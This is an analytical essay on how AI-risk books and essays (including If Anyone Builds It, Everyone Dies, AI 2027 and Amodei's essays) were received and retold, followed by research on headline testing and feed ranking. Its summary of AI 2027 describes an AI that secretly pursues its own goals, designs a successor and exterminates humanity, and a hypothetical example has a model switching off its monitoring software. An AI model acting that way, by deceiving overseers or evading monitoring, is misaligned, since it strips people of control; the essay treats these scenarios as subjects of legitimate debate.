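Some of the most disappointed readers were already worried about AI. Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, published Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, which found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". Transformer's *Book Review* concluded that the book wasn't the hoped-for masterpiece that would jolt governments into action. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the argument vague and abstract. Its writer had expected a detailed account of how AI systems work and why safety methods fail.

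The authors' choice of audience probably explains part of this disappointment. Before publication, a reader of Soares's announcement asked whether informed sceptics had tested the text. Soares replied that the focus groups were more like "completely uninformed folks", and that answers to well-informed objections would go online. A newspaper critic with a deadline would naturally judge the book without those online answers.

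*The title is reasonable* criticizes the book in particular for omitting MIRI's workshops with accomplished mathematicians on how to build an AI that lets people correct it. Nobody at the workshops came up with a really good idea, which is one reason the authors are so confident. Even a short account would have helped readers understand where the certainty came from. It would also have given critics something to dispute, since a few workshops are a very small effort compared with what companies could spend on the problem.

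### What certainty gained and cost

The title made the endorsements more striking. In *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a MIRI colleague admits having expected few people to publicly support a book with such an "unapologetically blunt title". Supporters argued that someone who sees the title and suspects the book was written by cranks will be surprised to find a Nobel laureate's endorsement on the cover, and that a timid title would have lost that surprise.

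Endorsements may also help with a problem that another reader of the announcement described. This reader said that ordinary people often listen to the argument that AI could cause human extinction, agree that it is interesting, and change the subject. Someone replied that this is sensible, because people hear alarming theories all the time and can't check most of them, so they wait until others they trust take one seriously. If that's right, a frightening title by itself gives readers little reason to act.

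The usual complaint among readers who take AI risk seriously was that the title leaves out "probably". *Book Review*, a favorable piece on LessWrong, would add that word before "dies" and otherwise agrees with the thesis. In a reply to *The title is reasonable*, a reader who thinks the authors are overconfident predicts that many people will reject the message because it is so hard to justify. The reader also says the claim is stronger than many practical measures require, but still thinks the book probably does more good than harm. A government would have good reason to act on a 20% chance of extinction, so an author who demands that readers believe extinction is nearly certain may lose potential allies unnecessarily.

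The best answer is that the authors really do think the danger is close to certain. A milder title would have misrepresented their view, and *The title is reasonable* rejects the charge of exaggeration on that ground. But sincerity doesn't settle whether the title is accurate. The post acknowledges some serious objections to the thesis:

- An AI with even slight goodwill towards people might spare them if doing so cost it little. The post replies that it would cost a great deal, because an AI that held back from using the Earth would fall behind in claiming resources across many galaxies.
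- There may be no clear line between an AI that can defeat humanity and one that can't. Engineers could then keep making a takeover harder while they used weaker systems to improve safety. The post finds this more interesting, although its writer rejects some of the assumptions behind it.

The word "It" in the title suggests that companies will one day build a single identifiable thing, which makes the second objection easy to miss.

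Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long followed both camps, observes in *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten that moderates and MIRI each hold their position honestly and also happen to think their own message is better public relations. Moderates think a cautious tone keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases. An outsider can't learn much from either side's confidence about tactics, since each would presumably say the same thing if it were mistaken. The campaign tests in which extinction messages ranked last can't settle whose tactics work better either, because the tests didn't have anyone read a book.

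### Other books about AI

Yudkowsky and Soares's book had many competitors. According to a summary of The Atlantic's *Publishing's New Microgenre*, publishers released more than 20 books in 2025 that explained, praised, criticized, fictionalized or used AI. Some sceptical books also had strong titles, including *The AI Con* by Bender and Hanna, who called extinction scenarios imaginary in Scientific American, and *AI Snake Oil* (2024) by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Greg Beato wrote the more optimistic *Superagency*.

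The Bodley Head published both *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and, according to a notice in Australian Book Review, *The AI Con*. Their authors disagree about almost everything, so the imprint evidently doesn't require its authors to predict doom. It may prefer confident authors to cautious ones, but two books are too few to tell.

Reviewers also treated books about AI as rivals in one debate. Marche reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book together with *The AI Con* and *How to Think About AI*, as Simanaitis (2025) notes in *A.I. Primers*. Becker, who dismissed their book in the Atlantic, had written a competing book, *More Everything Forever*. A reviewer in Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed* describes the target of Becker's book as Silicon Valley's dream of an ever-growing society in space. Sceptical books could therefore get attention from major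 reviewers without predicting extinction.

Sales would be a better measure, but total sales are not public for *The AI Con*, *AI Snake Oil* or *Superagency* either. No public count covers all the reviews of each book. One bestseller can't show that publishers reward extremity, especially since MIRI had unusually committed supporters, Yudkowsky was already well known, and the public was already interested in AI. A proper test would compare the advances and sales of many books, including ones that failed, and would also cover proposals that publishers rejected.

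### What an audience at Harvard took away

Buyers' opinions of a book don't show whether it changed their minds. The closest evidence comes from the Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares presented the book's argument and then helped study its effect.

About 180 people attended. 129 answered the survey beforehand, 113 answered it afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They could choose only from seven ranges, so the median's rise from 50% to 70% was a move from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The mean rose by only about six points, and is a better guide to how far the audience as a whole moved.

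The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The totals imply that the one remaining person, who had heard nothing about the subject, also gave a higher estimate. Familiarity had no significant relation to people's estimates before the event, so the differences seem to have appeared during it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts got more out of the counterarguments. A simpler explanation is that most of the experts had already heard the arguments, since eight of the ten didn't change their answers. The categories are also questionable because the survey asked about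 earlier familiarity only after the event, and people who had just learned a lot may have decided that they had known very little before.

These people weren't typical readers or typical Americans. Before Soares spoke, their average estimate was three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. The passage of time may explain some of that gap, but the audience's interest in the subject must explain some of it too.

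Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk didn't convince them, the matched group would make the talk look more persuasive than it was. Those who stayed may also have felt some pressure to give higher numbers when they answered the same questions again minutes after the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and point out that anonymity reduces it but doesn't remove it.

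Average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share of people who felt "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most, by 0.80 points, among those who had heard only a little before. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign of greater clarity. But a fluent speaker can also make people surer of a bad argument, which would produce the same results.

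To tell the two apart, the organizers could have asked newcomers to explain why training might give an AI goals nobody intended, or to state the best objection to that argument.

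## Bold, hopeful and restrained essays compared

Some well-known essays about AI allow a rough comparison of bold, hopeful and restrained writing, though none is a calmer version of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending in which AI kills everyone. That same month two computer scientists published "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written one long essay about AI's promise and another about its dangers. All four texts qualify their claims, so they also show what happens to qualifications when other people retell an argument.

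### The story of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* starts with a forecast that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material in a livelier style.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each AI system to speed up research on the next. By March 2027 it has an AI that programs better than the best humans, and by September it has one that is better at AI research than any human. This second system has not adopted the goals its makers specified, and it secretly designs a successor to serve its own goals. Researchers find worrying signs, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system. By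 2030 AI runs a vast robot economy. It then kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. In an alternative ending, the committee chooses to slow down and humans stay in control.

AI 2027 gives exact numbers even where nobody could know them. For example, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of one system in March 2027, and 25% of Americans approve of the company in July. Many of the doubts are in separate boxes beside the story. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything during 2027. According to one box, this could plausibly happen five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. In a later box, the AI Futures Project compares its task to predicting the chess moves of a much better player.

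Lifland explained this approach in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A detailed forecast gives people something specific to examine, but it is less likely to come true than a vague one. If a story depends on ten independent events that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But detail also makes a story easier to imagine, so the availability heuristic can make it seem more likely.

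A few weeks after publishing the scenario, the AI Futures Project reported in a blog post that almost a million people had visited the site and that 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and on Glenn Beck's show.

The audience figures also changed between accounts. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, wrote that over a million people "read" the scenario in its first few weeks. In 2026 Rodriguez and Cox wrote that millions had read it. That may be true by now, but people who visit a long web page don't necessarily read it.

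US Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo's team, and was worried. He was willing to discuss a pause in AI development but worried about what China would do in the meantime. *AI 2027* certainly got his attention, though it is less clear that it changed his mind. In *AI #117*, the blogger Zvi cited Vance's reading of it to encourage readers to write their own essays, since someone like Vance might read them.

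### How a likely year became a firm prediction

The title *AI 2027* contains a year but no probability. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode) for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The most likely year for AGI to arrive can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% over many later years. The mode is 2027, although there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. The median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2029.

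The AI Futures Project attributes part of the gap between the mode and median of its forecast to possible shocks. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each had an independent 30% chance of delaying AI, the chance of at least one delay would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A story that always follows the more likely path would still include none of these delays.

Some early coverage kept this uncertainty. *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column The Star published in launch week, described the text as a detailed fictional scenario about what could happen. Six weeks later, the New York Times published Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), under another headline, "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

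The larger errors came when the AI Futures Project revised its dates. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. Some implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027, some attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast that used Lifland's assumptions, and several compared the old mode with a new median or a similar midpoint estimate.

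A reporter who compares a forecast's mode with its median can report a delay that never happened. With the imaginary forecast above, the reporter would announce that AGI had slipped from 2027 to 2029, although the forecaster hadn't changed any numbers. Inc made a simpler mistake when it claimed in a headline that an expert had predicted AI "Would End Humanity in 2027". Humanity survives until 2030 even in the scenario's worst ending.

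The authors' medians for AGI really had moved later, though, so the newspapers were right about the direction.

| Forecaster | April 2025 | July or August 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | End of 2029 | 2030 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later. Before that, it had moved much earlier, from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. A reader who learned only of the recent delay might think he was steadily retreating from an alarming prediction.

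The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

The authors are partly to blame for the confusion. They admit that they hadn't displayed their old medians very prominently, and they added a note about the mode to the scenario's introduction only in November 2025. The scenario's title also gave people a year they could repeat without any caveats. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one author said they had written to the contact address of each publication. Only one publication replied, and it denied that its article contained any mistake.

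The modelling behind the dates also had problems. The critic Peter Johnson pointed out that one of the project's two timeline models assumed such strong acceleration that it would predict AGI within a few years from almost any starting point. The team conceded that they had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way", but said they had relied more on the other model. They later corrected a mistake in one of the scenario's graphs.

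The story has been a fairly good guide to the pace of AI so far. In its second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. It judged the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be nearly accurate. The chapter for mid-2026 was less accurate, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the story described. The biggest error concerned salience, because the survey chosen to track it showed no progress. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, but they are exact enough for other people to check the grades.

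### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, take more than 15,000 words to make the calmer case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies that transformed society, such as electricity and the internet. They reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts for treating AI almost as a separate species.

Their argument depends on the difference between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, describes four stages:

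1. Researchers develop new methods and capabilities, such as large language models.
2. Companies turn them into products, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early adopters try the products, for example by making simple apps.
4. People and organizations adapt what they do to the technology.

Rapid progress at the first stage doesn't guarantee rapid progress at the others. A model may do very well on a test long before anyone builds a useful product with it, and a hospital may then take years to change its practices.

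In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the decisive progress happens inside one company before most of society has adopted its best systems. The writer Anton Leicht objected that companies need successful products to justify ever larger investments. The AI Futures Project replied that private demonstrations would keep investors interested through the crucial period, which would last only about a year. It noted that Safe Superintelligence had reached a valuation of $30 billion without ever making a product. Slow adoption in hospitals and schools is therefore compatible with both accounts.

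Steve Newman raised another objection to the scenario's speed. The AI Futures Project estimated that superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research without AI's help, and that AI could reduce this to roughly one. Newman replied that every part of the research would then have to speed up enormously. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that can't go faster limits the speed of the whole job. If 5% of a century's work still has to happen at the old pace, the work takes at least five years.

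Ryan Greenblatt, whose answer the AI Futures Project endorses, argued that an AI better than the best human researchers wouldn't leave any hard tasks for humans to do slowly. He accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a bottleneck. This dispute is about how AI research works, and readers can't resolve it from the tone of the two essays.

The calmer essay also did well, although its attention is harder to measure. A writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly praised it for cutting through hype, and Narayanan and Kapoor announced that they would expand it into a book. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical LessWrong post from 2026, calls the essay "well-circulated" and says it is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true, a wish the critic admits to sharing. That explanation is only a guess, but it suggests that reassurance can attract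 readers too.

Some readers seem to have taken "normal" to mean "unimpressive". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion essay from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a surge of interest after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. They found the surge strange, and suggested that anyone who moved towards their view because of that disappointment might not quite understand it. Their argument is about how societies adopt technology, so the quality of one model is poor evidence for or against it.

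A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend new work, liked the label and thought it could become a catchphrase. The reviewer also expected it to cause "constructive misinterpretation", as people ask how anyone could call generative AI normal. The reviewer added that the essay's argument doesn't count against laws on present harms, such as deepfakes or lost jobs, a limit that a catchphrase would leave out.

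Other summaries kept the main qualification. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a short notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, repeats the sentence in which Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not understating AI's impact.

Narayanan and Kapoor's restraint also has a drawback, because it makes their view hard to test. If a technology can transform the world and still be normal, few events in the next couple of years could prove them wrong. Kokotajlo's team made it much easier for critics to catch its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their worldview can sound almost tautological, but they think it is worth stating because so many people believe in superintelligence.

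### Amodei's hope and Amodei's warning

The essays of April 2025 have different authors, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a claim from the reputation of the people making it. Amodei's two essays avoid that problem. Both also describe "powerful AI" the same way, as a system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

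Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what AI might achieve "if everything goes right". Its central prediction is that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. Amodei estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, come about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress in biology. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, five years would bring the same number as 50 years do now. Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

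The hopeful essay is full of qualifications. Amodei calls its predictions guesses. He is most confident about biology and less confident that poor countries will catch up. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favor democracy and peace, and admits that some of his ideas may be "unrealistically utopian". But he also defends detail for much the same reason as Lifland did, arguing that a concrete vision helps discussion more than an abstract one with many hedges.

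EDRM's admiring column *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* called the essay's optimism a breath of fresh air. The columnist wrote that Amodei believed many of its visions could begin to come true as early as 2026. Amodei gave 2026 as the earliest date for powerful AI itself and said it could take much longer. The five to ten years of medical progress would start only after powerful AI arrived. The column's sentence isn't quite wrong, because it includes "could" and "begin", but a reader could easily expect the cures several years too soon.

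The phrase "country of geniuses" spread more widely than the conditions attached to it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by June 2027, a few months before it loses control of its AI. Amodei then used the phrase again to frighten people.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. A national security adviser would have to ask whether they were hostile, whether terrorists or a dictator could use them, how they would affect the economy, and what else might go wrong in a world changing so fast. Amodei thinks an honest report might call them the most serious national security threat in a century.

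Amodei also limits his claims in this essay. He rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power, which he says treats a vague theory as proof. But he argues that training is unpredictable and could produce dangerous behavior for many reasons. For instance, an AI might imitate rebellious machines from science fiction or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. He thinks humanity's odds are good if people act carefully.

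One of the qualifications is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Amodei writes that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", but a few paragraphs later he gives powerful AI a "decent chance" of arriving within one or two years and a "very strong chance" of arriving within the next few. The disclaimer may cover only the dangers and not the date, but a hurried journalist could fairly quote either passage.

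Anthropic has caused similar confusion elsewhere. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks what probability the company assigns to that prediction, since phrases such as "we expect" suggest more than 50% but some of its other statements sound less firm. In cases like this, the degree of uncertainty is unclear even before reporters paraphrase the original statements, and giving even a rough probability would make it clearer.

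News outlets treated the warning as a major event. Amodei gave Axios an advance copy, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning to the world. The article kept one expression of doubt, quoting Amodei's line that it is "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough for such power. It also reported that Anthropic's new products were the talk of Silicon Valley, which is unlikely to have reassured readers who see alarm about AI as a form of advertising.

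In the Fortune article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, and the headline drew attention to the remedies, the least alarming part. A photo caption on the same page called the essay a warning about AI's "imminent risks" but left out Amodei's qualification that AI might not advance nearly that fast.

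In the 2024 essay, Amodei argues that fear is "not enough" to motivate people and that they also need hope. In the 2026 essay, he blames sensational voices for a backlash. He says that during 2023 and 2024, people with little evidence demanded extreme measures in language that resembled religion or science fiction, and that politicians then shifted their focus to AI's opportunities just as the real danger was growing. Amodei calls this an impression, and other explanations are easy to find, such as the money that companies and governments hoped to make from AI. He evidently thinks that some alarm is useful, since he also aims to "jolt people awake" in the same essay.

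### Promises with fewer conditions

Others in the industry have written about AI's benefits in much grander terms. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, quote this as an example of writing that treats AGI less as a technology than as a magical substance that will dissolve the faults of human institutions and leave pure progress. They object that such writing gives no realistic account of those institutions. Amodei at least explains why clinical trials are slow and how corruption could keep cures from the poor.

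Sam Altman's promises had a mixed reception. The admiring EDRM column described Amodei's as more specific and better grounded in science. *AI 2027* took Altman more seriously. Its introduction quotes his talk of superintelligence and a "glorious future" as evidence that AI companies are trying to build the systems in its story. A promise of abundance can therefore support a warning of extinction, because optimists and pessimists often agree about how powerful AI will become.

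### What the comparisons can show

*AI 2027* had almost a million visitors within weeks of its release in April 2025, and a reader in the White House. Its extremity may have helped, but so may its format and publicity. It was a story with charts and two endings. Its co-author Alexander, a popular blogger, promoted it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which presented Lifland as the top-ranked member of a forecasting project run by the research organization RAND. The team also gave many interviews, offered prizes for rival scenarios and offered to bet with sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor published a long argument with no characters or plot. If the two groups had swapped formats and publicity, the calmer claim might have attracted the larger audience.

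Amodei published his two essays in October 2024 and January 2026. Anthropic and its products became much better known in between, so a second hopeful essay might also have received more coverage than the first. Without readership figures for both essays, nobody can say which had more readers. All four texts compared here are also famous, and a fair test would have to include bold predictions and sober essays that hardly anyone noticed.

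Kokotajlo's team, which wrote *AI 2027*, has since published a scenario describing an outcome it wants. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of work on safety. Visitor numbers for its first weeks would allow a better comparison, although the second scenario had the advantage of the first one's fame.

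These essays are better evidence about what happens to qualifications when a text is retold, because anyone can compare the retelling with the original. Writers and editors dropped conditions from both hopeful and alarming texts, and some readers made the restrained one sound calmer than it was. The qualifications that survived were often in quotable lines, such as Amodei's "deeply unclear" or Narayanan and Kapoor's denial that they were understating AI's impact. The scenario's caveats about its dates were mostly in notes and boxes, which a headline writer could leave out without changing the story.

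## How headline testing and feed ranking reward strong claims

Many people know a long text such as *AI 2027* only from a headline, a post or a video title. Newsrooms and social media platforms often use people's reactions to choose which of these to show. A newsroom can test several headlines on readers and keep the one that gets the most clicks. A platform can predict how each user will react to each post and put the posts with the strongest predicted reactions at the top. Clicks and reactions don't show whether a claim is true or whether anyone understood it, so both methods could favor extreme claims about AI. Most of the evidence, however, comes from studies of negative headlines and political posts.

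### How a newsroom tests headlines

The best records come from Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012 that at its peak reached more users than the *New York Times*. Its procedure had five steps:

1. Editors wrote about 25 headlines for a story.
2. They picked the most promising ones for a test, usually about four.
3. The site showed different visitors different headlines at random.
4. For each headline, the site divided the number of clicks by the number of displays. The result is the click-through rate.
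5. Editors compared the rates and used the winner.

In one test of headlines for a story about cannabis, 0.94% of visitors clicked the winner, an in-joke with a swear word. A headline promising to make both sides angry got 0.79%. A headline close to balanced framing, which said that many things have both a benefit and a harm, did badly, at 0.60%.

The gap may have been due to chance, though. Upworthy showed each headline about 3,800 times on average. At 3,800 displays, click rates of 0.94% and 0.60% would mean 36 and 23 clicks, a difference that chance alone can easily produce. An editor who always keeps the winner will often keep a headline that won by chance.

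*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) combined 12,448 of Upworthy's headline tests from 2013 to 2015, which reduced the role of luck. The tests covered 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. The paper used a dictionary of positive and negative words to estimate how each kind affected clicks. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

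These are percentages of a small click-through rate. The average rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 displays. An editor couldn't see such an effect in a single test, but a site that runs thousands of tests could still drift towards negative headlines.

An increase of one standard deviation in the share of negative words raised the odds of a click by 1.5%, while the same increase in headline length raised them by about 4%. Publication date had a much larger association with clicks, with odds about 27% lower for each standard deviation later. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new. Facebook also changed its policies in response to Upworthy's methods, which may explain part of the decline. If novelty was the main reason, headlines about AI killing everyone should also attract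 fewer clicks as readers see more of them.

The researchers had predicted that words of anger, fear and sadness would all raise clicks. Sadness raised them by 0.7% per standard deviation, but fear lowered them by 0.7%, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Headlines with moral language also got fewer clicks.

Robertson and colleagues think the difference between clicking and sharing may explain this. A click is private, while people share things partly to show others who they are. Earlier studies had also linked fear and anger to sharing. If their explanation is right, a frightening claim about AI could lose a headline test and still spread widely on social media.

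The tests also measured negativity, which is different from extremity. "AI may replace some clerks" and "AI will replace every clerk" are about equally negative, but the second is far more extreme. Although Upworthy assigned headlines to visitors at random, its editors chose the words. A headline with an extra negative word usually differed from its rivals in other ways too, so the 2.3% effect may partly reflect those differences.

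### How a platform ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its current "For You" feed on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the notes to an update in May, X (2026) describes how the system builds a feed:

1. It collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches the rest of X for posts that match the user's history.
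2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
3. A model based on Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, predicts the probability of 15 actions for each remaining post. They include liking it, replying, reposting it, lingering on it and reporting it.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
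5. It lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and shows the posts with the highest scores.

The main formula is short:

score = sum of (weight × probability of the action)

X's feed ranking gives positive weights to likes, reposts and shares, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. X reports that it has removed all its hand-written measures of a post's relevance and relies on the model to learn from users' past behavior. Alarming posts can therefore do well without anyone at the company deciding that they should. If a user often replies to them, the model can learn to expect more replies.

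The May notes don't give the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a laboratory finds that an AI model switched off its monitoring software in 3 of 200 tests. One user posts that number and explains the test, while another posts that AI is already escaping human control.

| Action | Weight (invented) | Probability for the restrained post (invented) | Probability for the alarming post (invented) |
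|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 4% | 5% |
| Reply | 10 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Repost | 5 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Block, mute or report | −50 | 0.05% | 0.3% |

The scores are:

restrained = (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.005) + (5 × 0.01) − (50 × 0.0005) = 0.115

alarming = (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.02) + (5 × 0.015) − (50 × 0.003) = 0.175

The alarming post ranks higher, mostly because of the replies. Some of them may come from people explaining that the laboratory didn't find what the post claims, but the formula has only one probability for all replies, so a correction helps the post as much as praise does.

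If blocks, mutes and reports counted −100 instead of −50, the restrained post would outrank the alarming one, 0.09 to 0.025. With these probabilities, the alarming post ranks lower once the penalty is larger than 74, so the formula alone can't show that X rewards alarm. The formula also has no term for fear or hope. A post promising that AI will soon end all disease would get the same score as the alarming one if users reacted to it the same way.

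YouTube describes a broader aim, listing long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its recommendation system's two goals. According to YouTube's *Recommendations*, the system uses viewing behavior, likes, dislikes, subscriptions and surveys that ask people whether they were satisfied. It also considers a channel's reputation and gives prominence to sources that YouTube judges to be of high quality on subjects such as news and science. According to a YouTube help page, the surveys measure satisfaction, "not just watch time". In remarks reported by Search Engine Journal, YouTube's Todd Beaupré also said that the company tries to learn how viewers feel as well as what they do.

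If the system works as YouTube describes, a good reputation should give a careful channel some protection against a sensational one. But a sensational video can also satisfy its viewers, and YouTube doesn't explain on its *Recommendations* page how much each signal counts.

### What researchers found in real feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

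Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. The comparison largely rules out the possibility that people see angry tweets only because they follow angry accounts.

Users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall than the newest ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so people evidently spend time on posts they would rather not see.

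Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 in the study. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Hostility to the other side stayed about the same. A feed based on what people want to see about AI might similarly show warnings to people who are already worried and promises to people who are already hopeful.

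A later experiment casts some doubt on the idea that posts benefit from hostility. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 Americans install a browser extension that reordered their X feeds (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence, and marked any post with at least four. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others. Two control groups kept their usual feeds.

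People who saw fewer of the marked posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second. The reordering had no statistically significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

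Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect on engagement is probably small, but their results leave room for doubt. People shown extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but a real doubling would matter a great deal to a platform. The comparison of hostile and moderate posts also has a weakness. X's algorithm had already chosen most of the posts people saw, so the moderate ones may have been more engaging than moderate posts usually are.

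*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. 4,965 American users of X spent about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one, chosen at random. Some also ran an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

The median post in the algorithmic feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Posts collect likes partly because the algorithm shows them to more people, so the gap doesn't only reflect how likable the posts were. The posts in the two feeds also came from different sources.

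| Type of account | Share of chronological feed | Share of algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |

If the same pattern holds for posts about AI, people using the algorithmic feed will see fewer posts from newspapers and more from campaigners. They won't necessarily see more extreme claims, because campaigners can be careful and newspapers can be alarmist. Entertainment's share of the feed also grew more than activism's, which suggests that amusing posts do well against those that provoke outrage.

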